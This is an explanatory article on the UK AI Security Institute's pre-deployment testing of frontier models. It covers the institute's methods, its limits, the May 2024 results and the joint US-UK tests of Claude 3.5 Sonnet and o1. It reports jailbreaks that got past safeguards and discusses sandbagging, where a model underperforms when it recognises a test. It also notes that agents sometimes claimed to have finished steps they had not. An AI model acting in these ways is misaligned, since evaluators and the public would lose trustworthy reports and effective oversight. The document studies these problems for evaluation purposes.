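# The UK AI Safety Institute on how far pre-deployment evaluations can be trusted

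## The institute and what it says its tests can show

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests the most advanced AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as giving useful help with a chemical weapon or a cyber-attack. It often tests a model before the developer releases it, which is called pre-deployment evaluation. Since 2024 the institute has held that these tests produce useful evidence about a model but cannot certify it as safe.

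Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan launched the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a witness before a UK Parliament committee. In its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, ministers expressed hopes for medicine and clean energy, but also the fear that advanced AI could concentrate unaccountable power, erode public safety or threaten international security. The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced models, carry out safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. It had begun testing systems before their release by early February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. By April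 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026).

UK AISI is not a regulator. No law obliges a developer to give it a model, and it has no power to delay or block a release. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists both facts among ten gaps in the country's arrangements for AI safety. Before the institute was renamed, the government had promised to put it on a statutory footing and to consult on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*). When the committee published its findings in November 2026, the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The institute's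 access to models depends on the companies' goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) considered that goodwill no longer certain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

The institute's findings feed into its daily contact with developers and help them make "risk-aware deployment decisions", in the words of the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Because the institute can only inform these decisions, it depends heavily on the quality of what it reports. It has been unusually open about the weaknesses of its own measurements.

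### The statement of February 2024

The AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations on 9 February, three months after its launch. It had about two dozen researchers at the time of publication. It called safety testing "a nascent science, with virtually no established standards of best practice". Its evaluations were therefore not comprehensive assessments of a system's safety, and the goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". The institute would give developers feedback but would not warrant its accuracy. It also said it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions" made by the companies whose systems it tested.

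Some of the institute's caution is that of any public body that does not want a company to use its name as a seal of approval. But the institute also has scientific reservations. It described its results as preliminary and its own role as a "secondary check". It also kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could prepare a model to pass. That is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from fully checking the results.

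The institute lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, so it chose among them by estimating the risk that a system had harmful capabilities. The estimate drew on the computing power used in training and how widely the developer planned to make the model available. The lack of a UK AISI result therefore does not show that a model is harmless, because the institute may not have selected it for testing.

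### From a test result to a risk

The AI Security Institute gives its fullest account of what its tests can show in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from October 2024. By then it had published its first results, in May, and had run several pre-deployment tests. The institute judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, which it defined as confident assurance that a particular system is safe. An evaluation measures a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities at one moment. New tools, further training or better prompting can change both after release, so the institute wanted to repeat tests throughout a model's life.

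The institute nevertheless saw several uses for independent tests. Outside evaluators can check companies' claims about their own models without sharing the companies' interest in the result. They can also find attacks that a developer missed, so that the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards (the training, filters and other measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help). Governments can use repeated tests to track how fast capabilities are growing, and state evaluators can draw on national security knowledge that private testers lack. Imperfect tests can still serve all of these purposes, but they cannot certify that a model is safe.

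The post's most important argument is that nobody can translate evaluation results into assessments of risk without tracing the pathway from a capability to a harm, which the institute calls risk modelling. For example, whether a model's high score on coding problems makes an attack on a power grid more likely depends on which skills the attack requires, which of those skills attackers now lack, and what defences stand in the way. Risk modelling is difficult because the same ability often has harmless uses, much of the risk depends on factors outside the model, and describing a pathway in detail may require secret information about the people who might follow it.

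A risk model also affects the design of the test. If the feared attacker is a novice, the prompts should resemble a novice's, perhaps taken from recorded conversations. If the feared act is a cyber-attack, the tests must cover many branches of hacking, because the institute found that a model's performance varied greatly between them, so a poor score in one gave little reassurance about the others. Where testing the harmful act itself would be dangerous, evaluators have to use a harmless substitute, then show with specialists' help that success on it indicates the ability they fear.

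### Five kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is a set of automated questions. A second language model marks the tested model's answers against a guide written by specialists, whose own marking is used to calibrate the automatic marker. This method is quick and covers many topics. In its February 2024 document, the AI Safety Institute gave the example of 101 microbiology questions, on which language models' accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This is good evidence that models' knowledge increased, but it does not establish that a person using a model could do anything dangerous in a laboratory. In October the institute warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone.

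Agent tests measure what a model can do as well as what it knows. Evaluators give the model tools and run it in a loop so that it can plan and carry out a task in many steps. The AI Security Institute uses capture-the-flag tasks extensively. In these, the agent must find a string hidden in a target computer system, so a program can score success automatically. In a demonstration from the 2023 summit, the research group METR instructed an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. In one run, the agent researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

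In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. They may follow the defined steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. This produces detailed insight, but it takes a lot of labour and covers fewer areas than automated testing. The testers also usually try each scenario only once, so a failure may be bad luck.

Human uplift studies compare people who have an AI model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. They come closest to measuring how much the model adds, which is what matters for misuse. In one of the institute's first projects, with the security firm Trail of Bits, experts judged that language models might help novices with a limited number of the tasks in a cyber-attack. This finding was weaker because, as the institute acknowledged, nobody had measured what people could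 do without a model. Uplift studies are slow and need careful design, and the institute did not think it practical to run them in every area.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get help that the developer meant to block. The institute lists them as an area of testing rather than a separate technique, and evaluators can use both automated attacks and human experts. In work with the company Faculty AI before the 2023 summit, users broke a model's safeguards immediately with basic prompting. More sophisticated jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, took a couple of hours. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains that the institute runs these tests alongside capability tests because it expects safeguards to matter more as models grow more capable. Poor safeguards on a weak model may lead to little damage, but the release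 of a very capable model may depend on its safeguards holding.

### Elicitation and the tiers of testing

All these methods face the problem of elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the evaluator gave it a poor prompt or the wrong tools. To make the second less likely, the AI Security Institute rewrites prompts, adjusts settings, trains the model further on relevant tasks, circumvents its safeguards and builds software around it. Even so, in October 2024 it said that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit as much as a well-motivated attacker could. A success therefore shows that the model has the ability, at least under the test conditions, but a failure may show only that the evaluators did not elicit it.

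Evaluators will instead overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring. To avoid this, the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring, as is standard in machine learning.

Thorough elicitation takes time, and a developer about to release a product may not allow much. The institute therefore arranged its testing in three tiers, so that worrying or surprising results in one tier lead to more intensive work in the next.

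| Tier | Work | When it applies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests in many areas | A rapid search for possible concerns | A few days of testing; one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting |
| 2, standard | Manual elicitation, new attacks on safeguards, some expert red teaming | Tier 1 suggests a relevant rise in capability over earlier models | One to two weeks |
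| 3, elevated | Full expert red teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | A large jump in capability, or worrying findings in tier 2 | Several weeks |

The scheme saves effort only if the light tests catch the models that need a closer look. The institute accepted that tier 1 had low accuracy and might not reveal a model's most advanced abilities, and it said that how reliably lower tiers could stand in for higher ones was an open scientific question. A false negative at the start would be serious, because the institute would then have no reason to run the later tests that might correct it. The tiers were also still a work in progress in October 2024, and the institute described them as its "ideal end state".

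### What evaluators need from developers

Good tests depend partly on cooperation that the UK AI Security Institute cannot compel. It asked for a "helpful only" version of each model, one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, alongside the public version. It also wanted to switch other safeguards on and off and to train the model further. When a model refuses a request, an evaluator who has only the public version learns something about the safeguards but very little about what the model could do without them.

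Another condition was regular technical discussion with the developer, whose staff know which prompting methods work best and what their internal tests found. The institute can use those results to calibrate its own. It wanted enough time to test, check the results and report before release. It was considering doing most of the work on an earlier "proxy" model similar to the final one, though how similar the proxy would have to be was unresolved. Developers would also have to protect the tests, for instance by guaranteeing not to log them.

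The institute writes its test plans before it receives a model, a practice it compares to preregistration in other sciences. Staff document and approve the tasks, the human or model performance they will compare results against, the scoring rules and a draft report. Only the final prompts and settings remain open, since these depend on the model. Planning ahead leaves staff less to improvise under a deadline and makes it harder for them to choose a flattering or alarming analysis after seeing the results.

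### Thresholds fixed beforehand

The AI Security Institute described a comprehensive set of clearly defined risk and capability thresholds as a "gold standard" for using test results to make decisions on development and release. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that should trigger a specified action to reduce the risk. Each threshold would correspond to a pathway in a risk model, such as the point at which an AI model removes an obstacle that now stops malicious actors. Each would have its own tests, and evaluators would agree beforehand which results count as crossing the threshold.

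In October 2024 the institute had "begun work" to identify thresholds and had started to map pathways to harm, but linking each threshold to a defined set of test results was still an eventual goal. It also wanted a shared standard for what developers must do when a model crosses a threshold, but none existed. At a summit in Seoul earlier that year, 27 countries and the EU had joined a declaration that recognised governments' part in setting thresholds. Two years later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still put missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first in its list of gaps.

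The institute also wanted its tests to be useful for models below the threshold. If a task is too hard for any current model, a pass-or-fail score doesn't show how close the next model may be to passing. Evaluators can give partial credit or split the task into milestones, so that they can tell when models are nearing the threshold before one crosses it.

### The change of name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the institute would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team, working jointly with the Home Office, and was to work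 more closely with defence and national security bodies.

Ministers presented this as continuity. Kyle promised in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is not quite right, because one of the three case studies in the February 2024 document dealt with bias. In one test, a language model gave career advice to a teenager interested in French and history. It recommended diplomacy 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less so. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of a Commons committee that other programmes in his department would handle such matters.

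The announcement narrowed the institute's focus, but less than some press coverage implied. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* called it a pivot, and TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* contrasted the new focus with a wider idea of safety that includes misinformation and effects on society. The research agenda that followed in May 2025 still had programmes on societal resilience and on how AI systems persuade and manipulate people. In his letter, Kyle also included possible harm from the models themselves, without any malicious user, and instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

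### The view of the science after 2025

The institute still had doubts about evaluation after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. *Our Research Agenda*, published less than three months after the change, listed the field's problems as a lack of consensus on methods and language, immature measurement tools and "haphazard data analysis". The institute assigned one team to challenge its own claims and methods. Another team worked on elicitation, because without it policymakers and developers risk underestimating what models can do.

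The agenda also expanded on a concern the October 2024 post had raised only briefly, that a system might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model might recognise an evaluation and underperform, or behave badly only once it has evidence that pre-deployment testing is over. It might also misbehave so rarely that a few trials would miss it. If a model can do any of these things, longer testing and better prompts will not be enough to make a low score reassuring.

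In July 2026 an international network of public institutes completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers the choice of tests, comparable scoring, elicitation and record-keeping, so the 2024 complaint about "virtually no established standards" is no longer fully true. But guidance on how to measure a model does not determine what results would make its release acceptable. Network members were also still publishing on basic questions, such as what evaluators should share and what to prioritise when resources are short.

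The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a post of 12 October 2026, concerns the conduct of developers more than the science of testing. In it the institute argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk and oversee frontier systems. It offered to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Its position on its own authority was the same as in February 2024, but it now said that risks were emerging earlier, during development itself. A test shortly before release, however well designed, comes too late to prevent harm that a model can do during development.

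## The May 2024 tests of five public models

UK AISI (2024) published its first test results on 20 May 2024, in a post called *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five language models from major developers the month before, according to its *Fourth progress report*. The public was already using all five, so this was not a pre-deployment evaluation. The institute labelled the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and did not name their developers. Customers therefore could not use the results to choose a safer product, but each developer received detailed findings on its own model.

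### Hacking tasks

To measure hacking ability, the institute set 105 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model had to find a hidden string by, for example, writing a short program or sending queries to a server. The institute took 83 tasks from a public competition for high-school students and 12 from one for university students, and experts wrote the other 10 privately. The institute gave the models tools to run code and edit files, and added specialist software for the harder tasks. Each model had three attempts at a task, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

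The institute included private tasks because solutions to public competitions circulate online, and a model that had seen them in training could repeat them without being able to solve anything new. The models did about as well on the private tasks as on the public ones, so the institute concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the scores. But with 10 tasks, a single success or failure moves the score by 10 percentage points, so the check could have missed a modest effect of memorisation.

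The most capable models solved more than half of the school-level tasks. On the university-level tasks, they could sometimes work out what an unfamiliar file did, but they made no progress on other kinds of problem. The scoring rule was fairly generous because it counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on one attempt in three will solve a task at least once in three attempts about 70% of the time. This rule is reasonable for assessing the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes the figures hard to compare with average success rates. The institute also acknowledged that competitions designed for teaching may not cover the skills that matter most in a real attack.

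### Chemistry and biology questions

The institute asked the models more than 600 private, expert-written questions about basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Some imitated a novice's questions, including likely misconceptions, and others imitated an expert's. The models had to write out their answers, so they could not find the right option by eliminating the wrong ones.

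The experts in the comparison group had PhDs or relevant work experience. They could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most models did about as well as these experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave more incomplete answers. Purple beat the experts on questions that called for new experimental ideas in advanced biology. Some models invented function names when asked to write code for laboratory robots.

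Matching experts who had an hour and a search engine is a strong result for a chatbot, but the group of experts was small. Two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each question in chemistry and automation, and 11 divided the advanced biology questions among themselves. Motivation can also affect a human baseline. In later work on the same kind of test, described in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen paid people a base rate for each answer and a bonus for each correct one, and some people typed a short wrong answer to a hard question and moved on. A baseline that includes such answers makes the models look better than they are.

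### The automatic grader

A second language model marked the written answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The institute compared its marks with those of human experts on answers that had not been used to tune it. Less than 1% of the time, the grader marked an answer correct when the experts had marked it incorrect. The models' high scores are therefore unlikely to be due to the grader accepting wrong answers.

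Agreement was worse on what counted as partially correct. The institute measured it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The institute found a kappa of 0.52 between the grader and humans, and 0.8 between two humans. If all three grades were equally common, two graders would agree on a third of answers by chance, so a kappa of 0.52 would mean agreement on 68 answers in 100, and 0.8 would mean agreement on about 87. Statisticians have no settled rule for what is good enough. On McHugh's strict scale, which the medical paper *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes, 0.52 is weak and 0.8 is strong.

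The share of fully correct answers is therefore firmer evidence than the share of partially correct ones. For example, the institute found that Yellow gave incomplete answers more often than the human experts did, and its statistical test indicated that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. But such a test cannot detect whether the grader marks answers incomplete because of a model's writing style when a human would accept them.

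Partial grades can also distort an average. By default, Inspect, the institute's testing software, scores a correct answer as 1, a partial one as 0.5 and an incorrect one as 0, according to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*. If a grader gives partial credit to 20 answers in 100 that a human would fail, the average rises by 10 percentage points. In May the institute avoided this problem by showing the three grades separately.

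The institute improved the grader after the exercise. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen later reported typical agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 on finished question sets, using Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that suits ranked grades. The two figures are not directly comparable, though the later one suggests a better grader. The institute also began rechecking the grader whenever it tested a much stronger model or an unfamiliar model family, typically by having experts mark 50 of the new model's answers for each set of questions.

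A grader may also be consistently biased. According to UK AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, some studies have found that language models favour longer answers, or answers from models of their own family. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposed a statistical method for finding such biases during the evaluation itself. The method treats each score as the combined result of several factors, such as which model answered and whether a human or a machine marked the answer, and estimates the effect of each with a range of uncertainty. Evaluators can then correct for a grader's leniency, but they still need some human marks for comparison.

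### Agent tasks

In the agent tests, the institute sorted tasks by how long an expert software engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux computer, would take less than an hour. Long ones, such as building a web application, could take more than four hours and up to 20. Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and the institute did not test it on the long ones.

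The institute ran each version of a short task 10 times and each version of a long task five times, so the failures were not due to one unlucky run. It also read the failed attempts and found that on short tasks the models often made small mistakes, such as syntax errors in their code. On long tasks they began with good plans but did not test their work enough or correct early mistakes, and they sometimes reported finishing steps they had not completed.

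A weak result could also reflect poor supporting software, so the institute tested its own software on a public benchmark. It scored 25%, compared with 32% for the best published system. Better software might have raised the score on short tasks somewhat, but it is less clear whether it would have made any long task possible.

### Safeguard tests

The institute published safeguard results for four of the models, leaving out Yellow. It asked them plainly harmful questions from a public benchmark and a private set, first unchanged and then with a simple attack designed for each model. It developed each attack on a small group of questions and tested it on others.

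Without an attack, most models rarely complied with harmful questions, although Green answered up to 28% of the private ones. With an attack, all four models complied at least once in five attempts on almost every question. Counting the most compliant of five answers gives a higher figure than counting only one, but a real user can also ask five times.

A jailbroken model might comply and still give a useless answer. The institute could not easily grade the harmful answers, so it asked harmless questions on similar subjects and compared the models' accuracy with and without the attack. Accuracy did not fall substantially, which is indirect evidence that the harmful answers were also accurate. The institute did not test whether anyone could have used the harmful answers to carry out a harmful act.

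Basic attacks got past the models' safeguards, so strengthening those safeguards was worthwhile whatever the models' exact abilities. This made the finding the most useful of the May results to a developer.

### Inspect and what shared software can fix

The institute ran the tests on Inspect, which JJ Allaire created and the institute made open source in May 2024. UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of prompts, each with a target, which is either the ideal answer or guidance for marking. The solver produces an answer by calling a model once or by running an agent that takes many steps. The scorer marks the answer against the target.

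One of the tutorial's examples tests advice on computer security. One question in its dataset is how to store passwords safely in a login system's database. The target answer is a strong method of hashing, which scrambles a password irreversibly, combined with random data called salt. The solver adds an instruction to answer briefly, as a security expert would, and sends the prompt to the model. Suppose the model replies that each password needs its own salt and a slow hashing function. A simple text comparison would mark this wrong because the words differ from the target. The scorer instead passes the reply and the target to a grader model, which judges whether they match. Each match scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, and Inspect averages the points over all the questions.

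In a capture-the-flag task, the solver is an agent that runs commands in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and the scorer checks whether the agent's answer contains the flag.

Evaluators outside the institute soon adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar risks, gave up its own framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, according to UK AISI's June 2026 announcement of its *Engineering Playbook*. METR has built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and other government bodies also use it. Anthropic, Hugging Face and Groq have published packages that work with it. Meridian Labs, where Allaire now works, develops the software jointly with the institute.

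The tools around Inspect have also grown. Inspect Evals, a library that began in 2024, offered more than 200 ready-made evaluations by mid-2026, and the nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains it. In August 2025 the institute released a set of sandboxes, which it described in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands the model requests, so an agent's code cannot easily reach other systems. The institute helped its US counterpart, CAISI, adopt these tools. Inspect Scout helps evaluators analyse transcripts, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did, where they can find faults in a test that its score would not show.

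The *Engineering Playbook* brought much of this together on 18 June 2026. It covers the testing framework, the isolation of risky code, controlled connections to model providers, researchers' computing platforms, and the supercomputer capacity needed to run the largest open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

With shared software such as Inspect, two teams can give different models the same prompts and tools, grade the answers by the same rules, and check each other's logs when their results differ. They still have to agree on the settings. Inspect's standard model grader gives no partial credit unless the evaluator turns it on, and in the tutorial's example the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator chooses another grader.

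No framework can establish that a task represents a real danger. That requires risk modelling. If good advice about passwords has little bearing on whether someone can break into a hospital's network, running the test a thousand times will measure the quality of the advice more precisely but show little about the risk of a break-in.

### Two claims about the same results

The institute closed the May post by stating that its work "does not provide any assurance" that a model is "safe" or "unsafe". A few lines later it described the field of model evaluations as "new but maturing rapidly". The claims are compatible, because the science could be maturing even though its results in 2024 could not establish whether a model was safe. Better graders and shared software are signs of progress.

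The disclaimer is more convincing for the agents' failures on long tasks than for the jailbreaks. The jailbreaks proved that the safeguards could fail, but did not show how much harm would follow.

### How quickly the results dated

On 18 December 2025 the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public overview of two years of testing. The report covered the same four areas.

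| Area | May 2024 post | December 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | More than half of school-level tasks solved; little progress at university level | 50% average success on apprentice-level tasks; one model completed some expert-level tasks |
| Chemistry and biology | Most models similar to experts | Up to 60% above the expert baseline |
| Software tasks | 20–40% of tasks under an hour; no long tasks | More than 40% success on tasks of at least an hour |
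| Safeguards | Simple attacks worked on almost every question | Broadly effective jailbreaks found for every system, some only after hours of expert work |

The columns show the direction of change more reliably than its exact rate, because the tasks and scoring rules differ. In the later hacking tests, the institute averaged success over 10 attempts and graded difficulty by professional experience. On that measure, success on apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years in the field, rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The expert baseline in biology was 38%, so a model 60% above it would still score only about 61%.

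The chemistry and biology work had also gone beyond question-and-answer tests. In one human uplift study, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a laboratory procedure involving viruses. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This result covers writing the instructions, not carrying them out, but AISI also reported that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

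The finding on safeguards held up best. In every system it tested, AISI had found a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests, but the effort required had begun to vary widely. For two models released six months apart, getting answers to requests about biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes with one and more than seven hours with the other. Biological misuse is among the best-defended areas, and AISI saw much less progress elsewhere and in open-weight models.

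The institute cautioned that it might still be underestimating what models could do. Two weeks of work on one model's tools and instructions had raised its hacking score by nearly 10 percentage points. The December report was also soon out of date. The institute had found that models still struggled with realistic attacks that required success at several stages, but according to the AI Security Institute, two models had completed one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish by spring 2026. The institute had also estimated in December that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months, but by that spring it was doubling every few months.

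## The joint tests with the United States and who decides on release

By the end of 2024 UK AISI had published two pre-release tests of models. It ran both with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2024 the two institutes had signed an agreement to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff, according to the AI Security Institute. In 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

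The first joint test was of an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The second was of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December.

### How the institutes divided the work

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the institutes' tests as "separate but complementary". Each institute set its own tasks, and the two compared methods and discussed what the results meant. They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards.

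Both institutes had the models for only a limited period. Staff adjusted the prompts and tools on a practice set of tasks before running the full tests. They gave their findings to Anthropic and OpenAI before release, when the companies could still act on them. The public saw the Sonnet results four weeks after the model came out and the o1 results 13 days after.

The table compares each model with the best of the reference models, which were already public. The upgraded Sonnet was itself a reference model in the o1 exercise.

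| Test | Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public tasks (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK AISI) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US AISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
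| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking scores are Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of 10 attempts. In the machine-learning test, 0% means no improvement on a simple starting solution and 100% means matching the best human result. The o1 report lists that model's apprentice-level score as 46% in the summary but 36% in the detailed results.

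The two institutes' hacking tests ranked the models differently. Sonnet came slightly behind on the American tasks and slightly ahead on the British ones. o1 led by 10 points on the American tasks but trailed on the British tasks at the non-expert level. If only one institute had tested o1, OpenAI would have received results that looked more certain than the evidence justified.

### Biology and safeguards

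In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research and compared the models' scores with an existing baseline from PhD-level experts. Sonnet did worse than the experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well on data tables. It did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences when it could run specialist software. In the main test, o1 matched the experts only on data tables. It also matched them on cloning when US AISI had it answer each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

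In their o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a check on whether the multiple-choice format had inflated the models' scores. US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to produce their own answers, and scores generally fell. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the correct answer was 379, so the lower scores exaggerate how much less o1 knew than its multiple-choice results suggested.

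UK AISI did not publish its own biology findings on either model. The developers may have learned more, but the public has only the American results, which cover general laboratory skills and not knowledge of biological weapons.

US AISI got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases with publicly available jailbreaks. UK AISI used both public and private jailbreaks and could also routinely get past the safeguards.

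### A difference of one task

In the American hacking test, Sonnet's 32.5% against 35% for the best reference model means 13 tasks against 14. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI gave a standard error with each average, which estimates how far the score might have moved if the evaluators had picked a different set of similar tasks:

SE = s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the task scores and N is the number of tasks. When every task scores either 1 or 0, s is approximately √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share solved. For Sonnet, √(0.325 × 0.675) is 0.47, and dividing by √40 gives a standard error of 0.074, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 18% to 47%.

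The two models faced the same 40 tasks, and a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so comparing them task by task is more precise than treating their results as separate tests. With separate tests, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 11 points. The published success rates imply that two reference models, the older Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, tied for the best score. Each solved the same 13 tasks as the new Sonnet, plus one more in only one of 10 attempts. The difference is therefore zero on 39 tasks and one on the fortieth, which gives an average of 2.5 points with a standard error of 2.5 points.

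So even by the more precise method, the difference depends on one successful attempt. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt will fail all 10 attempts about 35% of the time. When US AISI ran the same benchmark again for the o1 exercise, the new Sonnet solved 35% of the tasks and the old one 32.5%, reversing their earlier order.

The evidence for o1's lead on these tasks is better. It solved 18 of them, including every task that any reference model solved and three that none of them solved. Its lead over the new Sonnet was 10 points, with a task-by-task standard error of about 5 points. o1 solved one of the three extra tasks on every attempt and another only once. All three were cryptography problems, so the lead may not extend to other kinds of hacking.

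The standard error accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. US AISI and UK AISI warned that it leaves out how much a score depends on the agent's design. The machine-learning test suggests that the set-up matters a good deal. Sonnet scored 57% in the first exercise but no more than 49% in the second, after US AISI changed the limits on time and the number of messages.

### The faults in the early o1

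The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. An agent can act only by issuing commands that the surrounding software can read, so a malformed command does nothing, and the agent may run out of messages on a task it had the knowledge to solve. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but US AISI and UK AISI cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests.

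These faults could easily lower o1's scores but could hardly raise them, because the agent must find the hidden string to pass a hacking task. Apart from sampling error, the scores are therefore a lower bound on what the model could do. UK AISI said it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

The lower bound applies to the model's ability, not to the help an ordinary user would get. The tested version lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public version, so the public version might refuse requests that the tested one accepted.

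UK AISI made some of Sonnet's failures more informative by giving it hints. In one task, the model had to exploit three weaknesses in a system. It consistently found two of them but could not exploit the cryptographic one, even with extra help. In another, staff gave it the right strategy and a partly written program, and it still failed to produce a working attack. The hints ruled out the possibility that Sonnet had simply missed the right approach, so US AISI and UK AISI could be more confident that it lacked the skill for those tasks. But this work needs an expert for each task, and UK AISI picked only three tasks for it.

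### What the disclaimer leaves a developer able to conclude

Both reports carry a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release". US AISI and UK AISI gave much the same reasons for this as UK AISI had given for its own tests, including that risk depends on factors the tests do not cover.

A developer could still use the results to judge whether a new model would give attackers much they did not already have. The institutes had tuned their agents particularly for the two versions of Sonnet, which would tend to exaggerate Sonnet's lead over OpenAI's models, so the lack of a large lead in hacking was mildly reassuring. But this reasoning assumes that the models already on the market are acceptable. A series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could all pass such a comparison while the total risk grew.

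The safeguard results were more conclusive, and Anthropic could be sure from them that people would get past Sonnet's built-in refusals and that it needed either stronger refusals or other defences. Neither company could learn from the reports what score should have made it delay release, because the institutes had set no threshold.

### Testing without the power to block

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, objected to this arrangement on 17 May 2024, three days before UK AISI published its first results. It accepted that evaluations have some value for exploring what models can do, but argued that companies can train a model on the test questions or choose the tests that suit them, and that a small change to a model can undo its safety features. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that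 the Ada Lovelace Institute also argued that a model's safety depends on where and how people use it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's main complaint was that UK AISI lacked power over releases and depended on the companies' consent. It cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers had not given the pre-release access they had agreed to. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute".

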